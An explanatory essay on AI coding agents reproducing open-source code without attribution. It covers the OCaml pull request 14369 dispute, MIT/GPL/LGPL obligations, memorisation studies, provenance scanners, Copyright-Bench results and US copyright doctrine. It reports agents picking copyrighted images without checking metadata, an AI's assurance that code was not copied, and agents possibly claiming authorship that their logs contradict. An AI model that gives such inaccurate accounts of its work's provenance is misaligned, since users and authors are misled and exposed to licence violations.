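# AI coding agents, open-source licences and the defence of not knowing where code came from

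## Open-source licences and the plea of not knowing where code came from

Open-source software is software whose authors publish the source code, the text that programmers write, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it. Most of these licences set conditions, most commonly that the author's name and the licence text stay with the code. Language models learned to program largely from open-source code. A coding agent is a language model that reads files, runs commands and writes code over many steps with little human input. Such agents sometimes reproduce stretches of open-source code without the author's name or the licence. The people who ship the result often say they did not know where the code came from. How much this defence helps them depends on copyright law, the licence and what exactly they did not know.

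### The OCaml pull request

A small group of maintainers decides what goes into the compiler for OCaml, a programming language. The compiler turns OCaml source code into something a machine can run. Outsiders propose changes through pull requests, which are sets of edits that the maintainers can accept or refuse. In November 2025 a developer named Joel Reymont opened pull request 14369, which contained more than 13,000 lines and added support for DWARF, a standard format for the data that lets a debugger connect a running program to the lines and variables of its source. OCaml's native compiler had limited debugging support, and Reymont needed more, according to 21CTO's *Why OCaml Maintainers Rejected a 13,000‑Line AI‑Generated Pull Request*.

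Reymont typed none of the code. In the forum thread *Native debugging for macOS (written by Claude, mostly)*, he explained that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, wrote most of it over several days. OpenAI's Codex reviewed the work and wrote roughly the last tenth, when Claude kept getting stuck. Reymont described his own part as "directing, shaping, cajoling and reviewing". He took responsibility for the quality of the result, writing that "Any issues should be addressed to me."

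Some of the files, though, listed Mark Shinwell as their author. Shinwell works at Jane Street Europe and contributes to OxCaml, the trading firm Jane Street's modified version of OCaml. OxCaml already had DWARF support. When asked why Shinwell's name was there, Reymont replied: "Beats me. AI decided to do so and I didn't question it." The programmer Joshua Stein (2025) commented only "Why are people like this?" when he quoted the reply on his website that month.

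Tim McGilchrist, an OCaml contributor, noted that many of the files looked like copies of OxCaml's. He was well placed to notice because he had worked on OxCaml support for the GDB debugger (linked in *Artisanal Coding Is Dead, Long Live Artisanal Coding!*, the earlier thread in which Reymont had announced his plan). Few generated functions are read by someone who knows the original code.

A reply in Reymont's later thread listed three similarities between the two bodies of code. Both lacked debugging data for OCaml's object-oriented features, made the same kind of change to an internal compiler structure called shapes, and printed values through Python scripts, although a plug-in built into the debugger was possible. The missing data is the strongest evidence of copying of the three, because anyone who implements DWARF from its specification will end up with many of the same parts, but two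 people working separately are less likely to leave out the same one. Reymont did explain the Python scripts, saying that a C++ version was possible but he "didn't bother".

Reymont also had an AI run what he called a code attribution analysis, and reported that it found "substantial differences". 21CTO says that Shinwell asked the AI and was told it had copied nothing, but Reymont's own post is the better source for who ran the analysis. Even if the AI was right about the differences, the 13,000-line change could still contain long passages copied from OxCaml while differing from it in most places. The only evidence for the comparison was a language model's summary of it.

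Gabriel Scherer, one of the maintainers, closed the pull request, partly because an automated tool that assigns copyright to real people creates legal ambiguity. His other reasons were unrelated to copyright: nobody had discussed the design beforehand, the project had too few reviewers for so large a change, somebody would have to maintain the code for years, and the OxCaml developers were preparing parallel work. He could have closed it for those reasons alone, without deciding whether the code was a copy. OCaml's contribution guidelines now rule out "plagiarised works", though a participant in JF's thread *Rejecting AI-generated code* points out that the project refused bad submissions before it had a written rule.

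The header with Shinwell's name is awkward for Reymont whether or not the lines came from OxCaml. If they did, the name was correct and preserved part of the code's provenance, the record of where it came from, who wrote it and under what licence. Otherwise, the pull request credited Shinwell with work he had never done. Reymont could not say which was true. He had accepted responsibility for bugs, which a contributor can do by testing and reading the code, but testing cannot establish where the code came from.

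### How copyright arises in code

Under the United States Copyright Act, copyright begins when an author fixes an original work in some lasting form, such as a saved source file. A work is original if the author produced it independently and with at least a little creativity. Copyright exists without registration, although the owner of an American work must register it before suing. Since 1989 authors have not needed to attach a copyright notice, so a file without one may still have an owner. The first owner is normally the programmer or, for work done as part of a job, the employer.

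Copyright covers the way a programmer expressed something, not the underlying idea or method. Anyone may write a function that sorts a list by a known procedure, but copying another programmer's text of that function, with the same structure and arbitrary choices, can infringe copyright. It is often hard to say how much of a short function is protected expression.

A copyright owner holds several exclusive rights, and the most important for software are the rights to copy, adapt and distribute the work. Anyone else needs permission to do these things unless an exception such as fair use applies. This default applies to every file on a public website, so an author who publishes code and says nothing about licensing has given no general permission to reuse it.

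An open-source licence is the author's permission for anyone to use the code on written conditions. The author does not have to negotiate with each user or know who they are. What the conditions require is a separate question from whether they apply to someone who never read them.

### What MIT, the GPL and the LGPL require

The MIT licence is the best-known permissive licence, one that allows almost any use if the copyright notice and licence text stay with the code. SPDX's *MIT License*, an entry in a widely used catalogue of standard licence texts, gives permission, free of charge, to use, copy, modify, merge, publish, distribute, sublicense and sell the software. The copyright notice and the permission notice must be included in "all copies or substantial portions of the Software". A company can therefore sell a product containing MIT code and keep its own source secret, provided it includes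 the notices, usually in a file of third-party acknowledgements. The licence does not define a substantial portion, so whether the notice requirement applies to a few borrowed lines is open to argument.

Complying with the MIT licence takes almost no effort for a developer who knows where the code came from, but it is close to impossible for one who doesn't, because the notice opens with a year and the copyright holder's name. Using a generic notice with the wrong name is no better than leaving the notice out.

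The *GNU General Public License* (GPL) requires much more. It is the standard example of a copyleft licence, which requires distributed derivative works (new works that recast or adapt protected expression from an earlier one) to carry the same terms, with source code. Section 1 of version 2 (GPLv2) covers exact copies of the source. A distributor must publish a copyright notice and a disclaimer of warranty on each copy, "keep intact all the notices that refer to this License", and give recipients the licence itself.

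Under sections 2 and 3, a person who changes the files must also mark them as changed, with the date. If that person distributes a work that contains or derives from the GPL program, they must license the whole work under the GPL at no charge. Anyone who distributes the compiled form must also supply the matching source code or, in the usual commercial case, a written offer to supply it, good for at least three years. These duties apply to distribution, so a company that runs a modified GPL program only on its own machines doesn't have to give anyone its source.

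A company with a closed product can fix a missing MIT notice by adding a text file to the next release. GPLv2 code is a much more serious problem, because the company may not be able to lawfully distribute the product on its present terms. It would then have to publish source code it regards as its main asset, remove the GPLv2 code, or get another licence from the code's owner.

The GNU Lesser General Public License, or LGPL, falls between them. Its drafters wrote it for libraries, collections of code that other programs use. Anyone who modifies an LGPL library and distributes it must keep the library under the LGPL and provide its source code. A separate program that only links to the library, or connects to it so that the two can run together, can keep its own licence terms. But under clause 6 of version 2.1, the program's distributor must, among other things, include the required notices,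 let customers modify the program for their own use, and make it possible for them to run it with a changed version of the library.

The OCaml compiler is licensed under the LGPL, version 2.1 or later, with an exception for linking. SPDX's *OCaml LGPL Linking Exception* dates the exception to 2001. It lets a developer link a program with a publicly distributed version of the OCaml core system and ship the resulting executable on any terms, without the extra requirements in clause 6. This matters because an ordinary OCaml program contains pieces of OCaml. The exception does not cover a developer who pastes OCaml's source code into an unrelated product.

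In the dispute over pull request 14369, the maintainers had no reliable account of who had written what, which was probably a bigger problem than the licences. OxCaml is a modified OCaml, and the LGPL requires distributed modifications to stay under the LGPL, so code from OxCaml should be able to return to OCaml on the same terms with its notices in place. The licence terms would have mattered much more if the same agent had put the same lines into a closed product.

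### Three claims inside one plea

"Nobody knows where the code came from" can mean that the developer did not know the source, that the agent has no record of it, or that the agent's vendor cannot trace it. People tend to make all three claims at once, but each needs different proof, and any of them can be true while the others are false.

The developer's claim that he did not know where the code came from is about his state of mind. The evidence for and against it is ordinary, such as what he had read, what he had worked on before, what colleagues had told him and what was on his screen. The claim can be sincere even if a file on his own computer shows where the code came from.

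A model can reproduce text that it memorised in training, and that text comes with no source attached. But an agent also opens files and web pages while it works, and the session log may list them. The claim that the agent has no record of where code came from may therefore be correct for one function and wrong for the next, and a developer who has not looked at the log cannot tell which.

Whether a vendor can trace the code depends on what data it kept and what systems it built. A vendor that still holds its training data might be able to search it for matching lines, while one that discarded the data might not. A developer who says the code is untraceable is therefore making a claim about someone else's systems. People with no access to the vendor may also be able to trace the code, as McGilchrist did just by reading the files.

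Reymont's reply combined two of the claims. "Beats me" was about himself, and "AI decided to do so" was about the tool. The second treated the tool's choice as an explanation, but people wanted to know whether Shinwell had written the code.

### True, careless and arranged ignorance

A developer who really did not know where the code came from may have been ignorant in one of three ways. In true ignorance, he had no sign that the code came from elsewhere, and ordinary checks would not have revealed it. In careless ignorance, he failed to follow up a sign or to run an ordinary check that would have found the source. In arranged ignorance, he suspected the answer and deliberately organised the work so that he would not learn it, for instance by switching off a filter that flags matches with public code or by telling the agent to delete author names from its output.

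Reymont's case looks like carelessness rather than deliberate ignorance. He knew that OxCaml existed and offered native debugging on the Mac. By his own account, he had tried to use it, had trouble with its packages, and thought of asking for paid work to fix them. In the thread where he announced his plan, a participant pointed him to the DWARF work already under way for OxCaml and suggested that he help with it. When the files turned up with the name of a stranger, Shinwell, on them, he "didn't question it", though the name was a plain sign of where the code came from. But he disclosed his use of AI in detail and left Shinwell's name in the files, which someone trying to hide the source would have deleted.

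Whether a developer's ignorance is true or careless depends on which checks are considered ordinary. Most developers check code by reading it, and Reymont says he did this, found the code clean and could follow its logic. Reading code helps catch errors but gives very little evidence of who wrote it, since copied code is often good code. A search for matching text would give better evidence, but reasonable people disagree about whether a developer must run one on every function an agent writes.

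### A test case

A simpler example makes the legal questions easier to separate. A developer at a software company asks a coding agent for a function. The agent writes 60 lines, 48 of which match code in a library licensed under GPLv2. The library's files carry copyright and licence notices, but the agent's function has none. The developer, who has never seen the library, puts the function into a product that the company distributes to customers without source code.

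He is better placed than Reymont was, because no header names another programmer and nobody has told him about similar work. His statement that he did not know the source is true, but on these facts it is true only of him. The agent may have opened one of the library's files during the session, including its notices, or it may have produced the 48 lines from what the model retained of its training. The matching lines may be routine code that most programmers would write in much the same way, or they may contain many choices that only the library's author would have made. The company may also have had a tool running that would have flagged the match before the product shipped.

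## What a coding agent can know about the source of its code

The 48 matching lines in the test case could have reached the developer's file in three ways. The model may have memorised them, meaning that training stored the text in its weights, the numbers that make up the model, closely enough for the model to reproduce it. The agent may have read the lines in a file or on a web page during the session and written them out again. Or the agent may have run a command that copied or installed the library's code, without the model writing any of it. The developer sees the same lines in all three cases, but only memorisation leaves no record of where they came from.

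### Why memorised code has no source attached

A company that trains a model collects a huge number of files and cuts their text into tokens, pieces a few characters long. During training, the model receives a stretch of tokens and assigns a probability to every possible next one. A training program then adjusts the weights slightly to make the token that actually came next more probable, and repeats this for trillions of tokens. Each file leaves many tiny changes in the weights, mixed with the changes from every other file, and the program does not store the file's name, address or licence alongside them. If the file had a licence header, the program processed it in the same way as the rest of the text.

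Most training text has only a faint effect on a model. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) uses the word "memorisation" only for specific training sequences to which the model has learned to give very high probability. Researchers call it "extraction" when a prompt makes the model reproduce such a sequence.

A model writes code by assigning probabilities to the next token. Software picks one and adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats. Memorised functions and new ones are both produced this way. Nothing in the cycle looks up a file, so the software has no source file to record. The session log contains the developer's request followed by the function, whether the function is memorised or original.

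The licence notice tends to be missing from a coding agent's output because it usually appears at the top of a file, and the developer has asked for one function from the middle. The text most likely to follow such a request is the function without the notice.

### What the session log records

To read a file or web page, by contrast, the model must write a command that includes its path or address. The program that runs the agent carries out the command and adds the result to the context, the text in front of the model while it writes. The log therefore contains the location, and usually the text as well. If 48 lines of output match 48 lines that the agent opened ten minutes earlier, there is little doubt about where they came from.

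The log can still lack the licence. Agents often read only part of a long file to save space, and an agent that opens only lines 200 to 300 never loads the licence header on line 1. In long sessions, the program may also replace the earlier part of the context with a summary, so the file's name may be gone from the context by the time the model writes the function, even though it is still in the log on disk. If the agent then answers "I wrote this myself", its log could show otherwise.

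An installed package leaves the most durable record. A package is a library in a form that a tool called a package manager can fetch, and the manager writes the package's name and version into a file in the project. These details make the licence easy to find. If the agent instead copies the library's files into the project, the command appears in the log, but the project itself may contain nothing about where the files came from.

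Programmers copied code in this way long before agents did. Jahanshahi, Vasilescu and Mockus (2026), in *Ensuring Open Source Integrity*, mapped direct copying between projects in World of Code, a research collection that approximates all open-source software. The projects' declared dependencies revealed only 2.43% of the copying they found, and 39.4% of the project combinations were at risk of breaking a licence. An agent that pastes in a function from a website leaves a log. If somebody keeps that log, the agent's user has a better record than most programmers had, because programmers typically left no trace of such copying.

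### What counts as evidence of memorisation

A match between a model's output and an open-source file does not prove memorisation, because a model can produce the same routine code without having seen the file. The usual test for memorisation, described in *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), is to give the model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage known to be in its training data and check whether it produces the other 50 exactly.

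*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) argues that such a test needs a comparison with text the model cannot have seen. The probability that a model generates a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If a model gives each token a probability of 0.9 simply because the text is predictable, it will produce a given run of 10 tokens about 35% of the time but a given run of 50 only about 0.5% of the time, so a short match is weak evidence of memorisation. The paper makes the comparison on Wikipedia passages with OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public. The model completed 7.54% of the 10-token passages from its training data and comparable passages from outside it at about a quarter of that rate, so roughly a quarter of the apparent memorisation was ordinary predictability.

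Their remedy is to score a set of control passages from outside the training data and to claim memorisation only for a passage whose probability is higher than that of nearly all the controls. With 99 controls, an unseen passage would score higher than all of them by chance one time in a hundred. Failing the test doesn't prove that a passage wasn't memorised, because a different prompt might have produced it.

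When told to repeat passages in its prompt, a chat version of OLMo 2 did so equally well whether or not the passages came from its training data. Coding agents spend much of their time with other people's files in context, and an agent's reproduction of a file it has just opened does not indicate whether its model memorised that file.

A model may also never output text it has memorised. Cooper and colleagues found that a 50-token passage from a book could pass the test for memorisation even when Llama 3.1 70B gave it a probability only a little above 10<sup>-27</sup>, because comparable unseen text scored lower. A passage that unlikely would not appear in any realistic number of attempts.

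### Older measurements of copied code

*CodeIPPrompt* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) prompted the code models and commercial products of the time with material from licensed code, and all of them reproduced licensed code. *On the Possibility of Breaking Copyleft Licenses When Reusing Code* (Colombo, Mariani and colleagues, 2025) generated more than 70,000 functions with ChatGPT to see how often they mirrored copyleft code. More context made this more likely, according to the summary in *CodeGenLink* (Bifolco, Annicchiarico and colleagues, 2025). If that still holds, users of agents may face a higher risk, because agents work with far more context than a chat window did.

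The most careful of the older tests is LiCoEval. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *LiCoEval*, wanted a threshold of similarity high enough to rule out independent creation, an idea they took from American copyright cases, where it goes by the name of striking similarity. They had WizardCoder, a model with public training data, complete 10,000 Python functions that it had seen in training and 10,000 that it had not. Text similarity alone did not separate the two groups, since the model sometimes reproduced a simple unseen function perfectly. A combination of four conditions did:

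- The original function's body is longer than 10 lines.
- Its cyclomatic complexity, roughly the number of separate paths through the code, is above 3.
- The text similarity is above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, taking the highest of three measures.
- At least one comment is identical.

Comments are good evidence because programmers can word them however they like. Twenty-four completions met the four conditions, all from the training data. A second round with new functions and an additional model produced 33 more, also all from the training data. Five developers and three software lawyers then reviewed those 33 pairs without knowing where they came from, and on average each ruled out independent creation for 32.

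The threshold misses a good deal of similar code. One completion had a similarity of 0.88 to a 27-line original but did not meet the threshold, because the original had too few branches and the two had no comments in common. However, Xu and colleagues built their benchmark from files that many projects had copied, with a median of 54 projects per file, and models memorise repeated text more readily. The resulting rates are probably too low for the benchmark's functions and too high for ordinary code.

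The benchmark has 4,187 Python functions. Xu and colleagues gave 14 models the lines leading up to each function and asked for the body. Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced strikingly similar code for 2.01% of them, GPT-4o for 1.12% and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 for 0.88%. The highest rate was 2.17%, from Codestral, and one small model had no matches. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so their rates are not estimates for the agents now on sale.

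StarCoder2's results have encouraged the idea that companies can solve the problem by choosing their training data, but they are weak evidence for it. Its developers had removed copyleft files one at a time, and none of its 13 matches were to copyleft code. Across all 14 models, though, only about one match in 17 was to copyleft code, so a model with 13 matches could easily have had none by chance.

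### Newer measurements

Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, measured copying in four open models and five programming languages. They compared each model with an earlier or less trained version of itself that had had less exposure to the functions being tested. They did not count functions that both versions reproduced, since the later training might not have been the cause. They sampled up to 5,000 functions per data set, each 10 to 50 lines long, and kept only those with logic that an owner might want to protect. The prompt was the function's first line and up to 250 tokens of the code before it.

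OLMo-3-32B gave near-verbatim completions for 1.6% of one set of Python functions, but its earlier version already did so for 1.2%. Meeus and colleagues therefore attributed only 0.5% to the later training. This is not exactly the difference between the two figures because each version matched some functions that the other did not. Across all their set-ups, the share attributed to later training was between 0.3% and 1.0%.

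They then looked for functions that the model had reproduced in different words. A coding agent wrote ten test inputs for each function, ran the original and the model's version, and compared everything the two did. A function counted as functionally memorised if the two behaved identically on at least 80% of the inputs, their text differed, and the earlier version of the model failed the same test. Between 0.3% and 3.4% of functions met these conditions. In one case, the original contained fixed values for particular cities. OLMo-3-32B wrote the same logic in a completely different structure, and its earlier version produced something unrelated.

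Some of this may reflect skill rather than memory, as Meeus and colleagues acknowledge, because the later training could also have made the model a better coder. That explanation is hard to believe for the city values, which coding skill would not supply. Functions that the model reproduced in different words had an average of 83 functions with similar meaning in the training data, against 14 for functions it did not reproduce. A model that has seen the same logic written 80 ways is less likely to reproduce any one version word for word, and it may make little sense to ask which of the 80 was the source.

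The best evidence that commercial models have memorised open-source code comes from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from open-source Python projects, each with the fix that a person originally wrote. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), another model spent up to 15 turns trying to get GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to recall the problems. All three reproduced original fixes or the exact wording of the problems for some tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word and named the file it came from. Such cases were much rarer on SWE-bench Pro, a newer set, and no model recalled a complete fix verbatim. The fixes that OpenAI printed are a few lines long. Because the questioning was deliberate, the results show that recent commercial models contain retrievable open-source code, but not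 how often they produce it unasked.

Chong, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) tested models on tasks closer to ordinary work in *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?*. They asked GPT-4o, Ministral3 and Qwen3-Coder to make 212 bug fixes and small improvements in eight projects, including the video software FFmpeg. Success rates ranged from 0% to 60% depending on the project, and in many cases the models succeeded by repeating changes from their training data.

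Most of these rates come from prompts that contained the opening lines of the original code. A developer who describes a function in his own words gives the model much less of a cue, so the rate should be lower. But an agent working in a modified copy of a well-known project has the code that surrounded the original in its context, so the laboratory rates may be about right in that case.

### Asking the model where its code came from

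Whenever a model's output was strikingly similar to existing code, Xu and colleagues asked the model for that code's licence. GPT-4o was right 74% of the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 69%, and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 never. On permissively licensed code, a model could do about as well as GPT-4o by guessing. Apache 2.0 covered 84% of the benchmark's permissively licensed functions, so always answering "Apache 2.0" would have been right about as often as GPT-4o, which scored 85% on its permissive matches. Copyleft code is a better test because that guess would always be wrong. The 14 models produced 25 matches to copyleft code and named the licence correctly for two, both from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Xu and colleagues suspect that some vendors filter out answers that identify code as copyleft, but guessing would produce the same pattern.

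Asking the model for a link works no better. Bifolco and others tested this with Gemini and Bing Copilot in *Do LLMs Provide Links to Code Similar to what they Generate?* (2025). The models gave many links, but only a few were likely to be the code's true origin. A model has no access to a record of its training, so it generates the link from probabilities, as it did the code, and can easily produce a plausible address.

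The model's recall of file names in OpenAI's exercise is a partial exception, since a model can memorise a name together with the code. But the questions in that exercise already identified the project. Tracing an unlabelled function to its project is harder, and the developer can only tell a remembered name from an invented one by looking it up.

CodeGenLink, a research extension for the GitHub Copilot coding assistant, looks for possible sources of generated code and their licences. It uses a language model with web search to find related pages, then compares the code on them with the generated code. It measures how similar the text is and also runs a clone detector, a program that finds duplicated code. The extension discards any page below a similarity threshold that the user sets. For the remaining pages on GitHub, it looks for a licence in the project's GitHub record, then in its licence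 file. For those on other sites, it uses the site's general terms or searches the page for licence names.

When Bifolco and colleagues tested the extension on 100 tasks from real projects, its search returned 263 links, of which human judges considered 14 highly relevant. The extension filters links much better than it searches for them. At the strictest clone-detection setting, every link it displayed was relevant, and 120 of the 131 licences it found for these tasks were correct. Nobody knows how many true sources it missed, because there is no collection of generated code with confirmed origins to test it on. A hit shows only that similar code exists at that address, and that code may itself be a copy or have been generated by another model.

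### Filters and snippet scanners

Some coding tools check their suggestions for matches with public code. In 2022 Copilot gained an option to block any suggestion with 150 or more characters that matched public code, not counting spaces and line breaks, according to GitHub's *Preview* (2022). Users can now choose to allow such suggestions and see references, which list the repositories where the code occurs and the licences it may be under. Some Copilot products can only show references and can't block matches, according to GitHub's *Find matching code*.

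GitHub's *Code referencing* describes a tool that compares a suggestion and the code around it, about 150 characters, with an index of all public repositories on GitHub. The index does not cover private repositories or code hosted elsewhere. For suggestions that appear as the developer types, the tool checks only those the developer accepts without altering. Matches typically occur in less than 1% of suggestions.

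In the test case, 48 consecutive lines of about 30 characters each would come to about 1,440 characters, nearly ten times the 150 matching characters in a row that the filter needs. If the library is public on GitHub and the filter is on, the filter should catch them easily. But if the agent has renamed a variable that appears in every third line, the longest unchanged run is under 90 characters, and the filter will find nothing.

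Several kinds of scanner check finished code. The commercial tools reviewed in *Open Source, Hidden Costs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) collect names, version numbers and hashes from a project and look them up in a database. A hash is a short number computed from a piece of text. When a hash covers a whole file, changing one character gives a completely different number, so this method finds unchanged files but misses a function pasted into a larger file.

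Snippet scanners were built to find pasted functions. One common method, Winnowing, strips out the formatting and computes a hash for every overlapping run of a fixed number of characters. From each group of neighbouring hashes it keeps only the smallest, which makes the collection small enough to search. Two files that share a long enough passage will always share at least one of these hashes, wherever the passage occurs. Because the runs are short, the method can still find a match when an occasional variable has been renamed. Renaming throughout leaves few matching runs. Some clone detectors address this by replacing every name with the same placeholder before they compare, but they too fail to match the code when someone reorganises it.

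The size of the reference database matters as much as the matching method. Benito Bethencourt, in *LLM-generated code and open source license compliance*, describes a study that applied Winnowing with a reference collection 35 times larger than LiCoEval's and found much higher rates of similarity. OpenChain Project's *How big is the risk of using LLM-generated code* (2025), which announced a talk on the research by Oscar Goñi, calls such matching a preliminary indicator for fuller analysis. This caution is right because a larger collection also contains more routine code that a model can match by accident.

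Text matching misses most copied code that has been restructured. Meeus and colleagues found that it missed 92.2% of the functions that OLMo-3-32B reproduced with the same behaviour. Of the functions it did flag, 66.9% shared wording with the original but behaved differently. Using a language model as a judge worked better. At a false-positive rate of 1%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 68% of the functional copies in one Python set, compared with 26% to 29% for the text measures. Running the code was even more reliable but took two to five minutes per function.

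All of those comparisons started with a known original. A company checking an agent's output has only the output, so it would first have to find the right original among millions of projects. Text search is fast enough for that but fails on restructured code, and the methods that recognise restructured code are too slow to run on every project.

### Copyright-Bench: agents with the licence in reach

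*Copyright-Bench* (Hui, Bloomfield and Kolt, 2026) tests whether agents look for a source when they could find it with one command. It uses images rather than code, so it is evidence about agents' habits but gives no rate for copied software.

In one experiment, agents received a folder of 200 photographs. Half were public-domain pictures from the US National Park Service and half were copyrighted pictures from a commercial library, matched in subject and quality and without visible watermarks. The agent had to pick one for the front page of a hiking website, for T-shirts and caps, or for the cover of a presentation to investors. It could view each picture and use a separate command to display the metadata, which included either a copyright notice or a public-domain statement. Every task could be done using only public-domain pictures.

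Each task had four framings. The first did not mention copyright, the second told the agent to choose a picture the user could legally use under US copyright law, and the third said the job was urgent. The fourth also said the job was urgent, and told the agent not to worry about whether the user had the right to use the picture. Hui and colleagues ran 11 models, released between May 2024 and December 2025, 240 times on each combination, and had 176 people without legal training do the same tasks. The table gives the percentage of website runs that ended with a copyrighted picture.

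| Framing | People | Claude 4.5 Opus | GPT-5.2 | Llama-4-Scout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 35.7 | 38.3 | 40.4 | 49.6 |
| Respect copyright | 0.0 | 10.8 | 12.9 | 24.2 |
| Urgent | 33.3 | 40.0 | 42.5 | 53.3 |
| Urgent, don't worry about copyright | 46.7 | 19.6 | 25.8 | 64.6 |

Since half the pictures were copyrighted, choosing blindly would give a failure rate of about 50%. Under the neutral framing, Llama-4-Scout did no better than that, and Claude 4.5 Opus, which had the lowest average rate of the 11 models, still failed 38.3% of the time. Adding one sentence about copyright cut Claude's rate to 10.8%. It had the same pictures and commands both times, so in most of its failures under the neutral framing, it could have checked but didn't. The other two tasks gave nearly identical results.

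When told not to worry about copyright, all seven proprietary models chose fewer copyrighted pictures than under the neutral framing, perhaps because any mention of copyright prompts a check. The four open-weights models chose more. Llama-4-Scout chose copyrighted pictures 64.6% of the time, well above the rate expected from blind choice, so a failure to check cannot fully explain its result.

The human figures are less reliable than they seem because the 176 people were split across three tasks and four framings, which leaves about 15 per combination. If the true violation rate were 10%, a group of 15 would still show no violations about one time in five. Across the three tasks, though, people told to respect copyright chose a copyrighted picture only about once in 44 attempts, so they were probably more careful than the agents. Without the reminder, people and the better agents were about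 equally careless.

Hui and colleagues also read the records of 100 runs in which GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Opus or Qwen-3VL had chosen a copyrighted picture. In about 45, the agent never opened the metadata. In about 25, it opened the metadata but used the picture anyway, either because it assumed that the user had cleared everything in the folder or because it lost track of which pictures it had ruled out. In about 10, it noted the risk but put the user's instructions first. The rest involved miscellaneous errors, such as reasoning about a file that did not exist. When Hui and colleagues removed the copyright information from the metadata, many models chose copyrighted pictures substantially more often.

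They suggest extending the benchmark to agents that choose between software libraries. Agents might do better with code than with pictures, because a licence header is part of the file and an agent that reads from the top will have it in context without a separate command. But they might do worse, because open-source licences attach conditions that an agent would have to understand, whereas the pictures were either free to use or not.

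### Which ignorance looking would cure

The developer in the test case can start with the session log. If the agent opened one of the library's files, the log contains the file's path, and a search for any distinctive line of the function will find it in about a minute. If the agent installed or copied the library, the log contains the command. In both cases the claim that "nobody knows where it came from" is false, and the developer stays ignorant only if he doesn't check. Whether the agent's reading counts as his knowledge is a question of liability law.

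If the log has no trace of the library, the lines came from the model's memory or are similar by coincidence. The model has no record of the source, so the agent cannot tell him which, and its assurance that the code is original is very weak evidence. But a filter or snippet scanner can easily find 48 lines that match a public library word for word, and the result will often include the licence. Finding no match is weaker evidence than finding one, because the original may be outside the scanner's database.

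The defence of not knowing is strongest when the model has memorised a function and written it out in a different form. The log doesn't show where the function came from, a text search finds nothing, and the slower methods need an original to compare with. The vendor might find candidates if it kept its training data, but no ordinary check would have told the developer the source. This is also when the code least resembles the library's text, which affects whether it is legally a copy at all.

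## When generated code is a copy or a derivative work

The licence on the GPLv2 library matters to the developer in the test case only if he needed permission to use the 48 matching lines. If the lines match by coincidence, or contain nothing that copyright covers, he did not. To win an infringement case in an American court, the library's owner would have to prove that:

- the owner holds a valid copyright in the library,
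- the developer's lines came from the library, and
- the copied lines contain enough protected expression to infringe.

The validity of copyright in hand-written code is rarely in dispute, because the law requires little originality. Ownership can be harder to prove in open-source projects. Hundreds of people may have written one library, and each normally owns the copyright in their own lines unless they signed it over. A maintainer who neither wrote the 48 lines nor has an assignment from the person who did may have no claim to them.

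### Copying in fact

An agent's session log can prove copying directly if it shows the agent opening the library's file. Without such a record, the copyright owner has to rely on circumstantial evidence. Judge Walker wrote in *Computer Associates International, Inc. v. Altai, Inc.* (1992) that owners usually do this by showing that the defendant had access to the work and that the two works are substantially similar. *Altai* is the leading American decision on how far copyright protects a program's structure.

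Access means a reasonable possibility that the defendant had the chance to see or copy the work. Mukherjee and Chang (2026) point out in *Copyright Laundering Through the AI Ouroboros* that courts now often infer access when a work is widely available online. A library that has been on GitHub for years would easily qualify.

Courts compare the two works for two purposes, and they often use the phrase "substantial similarity" for both. To find out whether copying happened, they can use any shared detail, including details that copyright does not protect. A misspelt comment or a repeated bug may be better evidence than a hundred matching lines of competent code. Walker reasoned that two programs with the same efficient structure are as likely to be independent as copied, because programmers all aim for efficiency and a task may have only a few efficient solutions.

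A copyright owner who cannot show that the defendant had access to the work may still win if the two works are too alike for coincidence to be believable. Xu and colleagues based their benchmark on this standard, called striking similarity. Similarity alone is not always enough. In 1984 a federal appeals court ruled for the Bee Gees against the songwriter Ronald Selle, although his expert had testified that "How Deep Is Your Love" was too close to Selle's song to be independent. Selle had almost no evidence that the band could have heard his song. Owners of public open-source code seldom have that problem.

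### Independent creation by a trained model

Two people who write the same text independently do not infringe each other's copyright. Judge Learned Hand wrote in the 1930s that a man who had never known Keats's "Ode on a Grecian Urn", but by some magic composed it anew, would be an author with a copyright of his own. The developer in the test case has never seen the library either, but this defence may not protect him, because the model that wrote the lines may have been trained on them.

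Both opposing answers appear in a discussion on LWN, a Linux news site. A commenter called ballombe (2025), in *How to check copyright?*, compared the model to a programmer in a clean room, where the people who write the new code must never have seen the old code. A model that has trained on all of GitHub fails that condition. Another commenter, mb, replied that only the training program had access to the code, and that the program that later runs the model and produces the output receives just the weights.

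Mb's distinction works if the weights hold only general lessons about programming, but not if they hold a memorised passage. Someone who learns a poem by heart and dictates it to a friend has caused the friend to copy it, even though the friend never saw the book. If the 48 lines passed from the library into the weights and out again, they were copied from the library, however many programs they went through.

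In *Altai*, the copied code reached the company through an employee. Computer Associates sold a scheduling program for IBM mainframes, with a component called ADAPTER that let it run on different operating systems. Claude Arney, who had worked on ADAPTER, left for the rival firm Altai in 1984 and took the source code with him. He used it to write about 30% of an Altai program called OSCAR, and nobody else at Altai knew. The company apparently learned of the copying when Computer Associates sued in 1988. It conceded liability and paid $364,444. OSCAR was not an independent creation, even though Altai's president had never seen ADAPTER's code.

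An agent is not an employee, and liability law determines whether a company is responsible for its agent as it is for its staff. Independent creation depends on where the code came from, so the developer's own ignorance can't establish it when the agent wrote the code. American courts treat even unconscious copying as copying.

Training a model on the library does not prove that the model's output is a copy or a derivative work. According to Mukherjee and Chang, the Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, has suggested only that such training might show access, meaning an opportunity to copy. A programmer who once read the library can still write an ordinary loop without copying from the library, and so can a model. Another commenter in the LWN thread, farnz, points out that a developer whose model had access can no longer argue that copying was impossible, but can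 still argue that the similar parts are unprotected or that the new code does not derive from the old.

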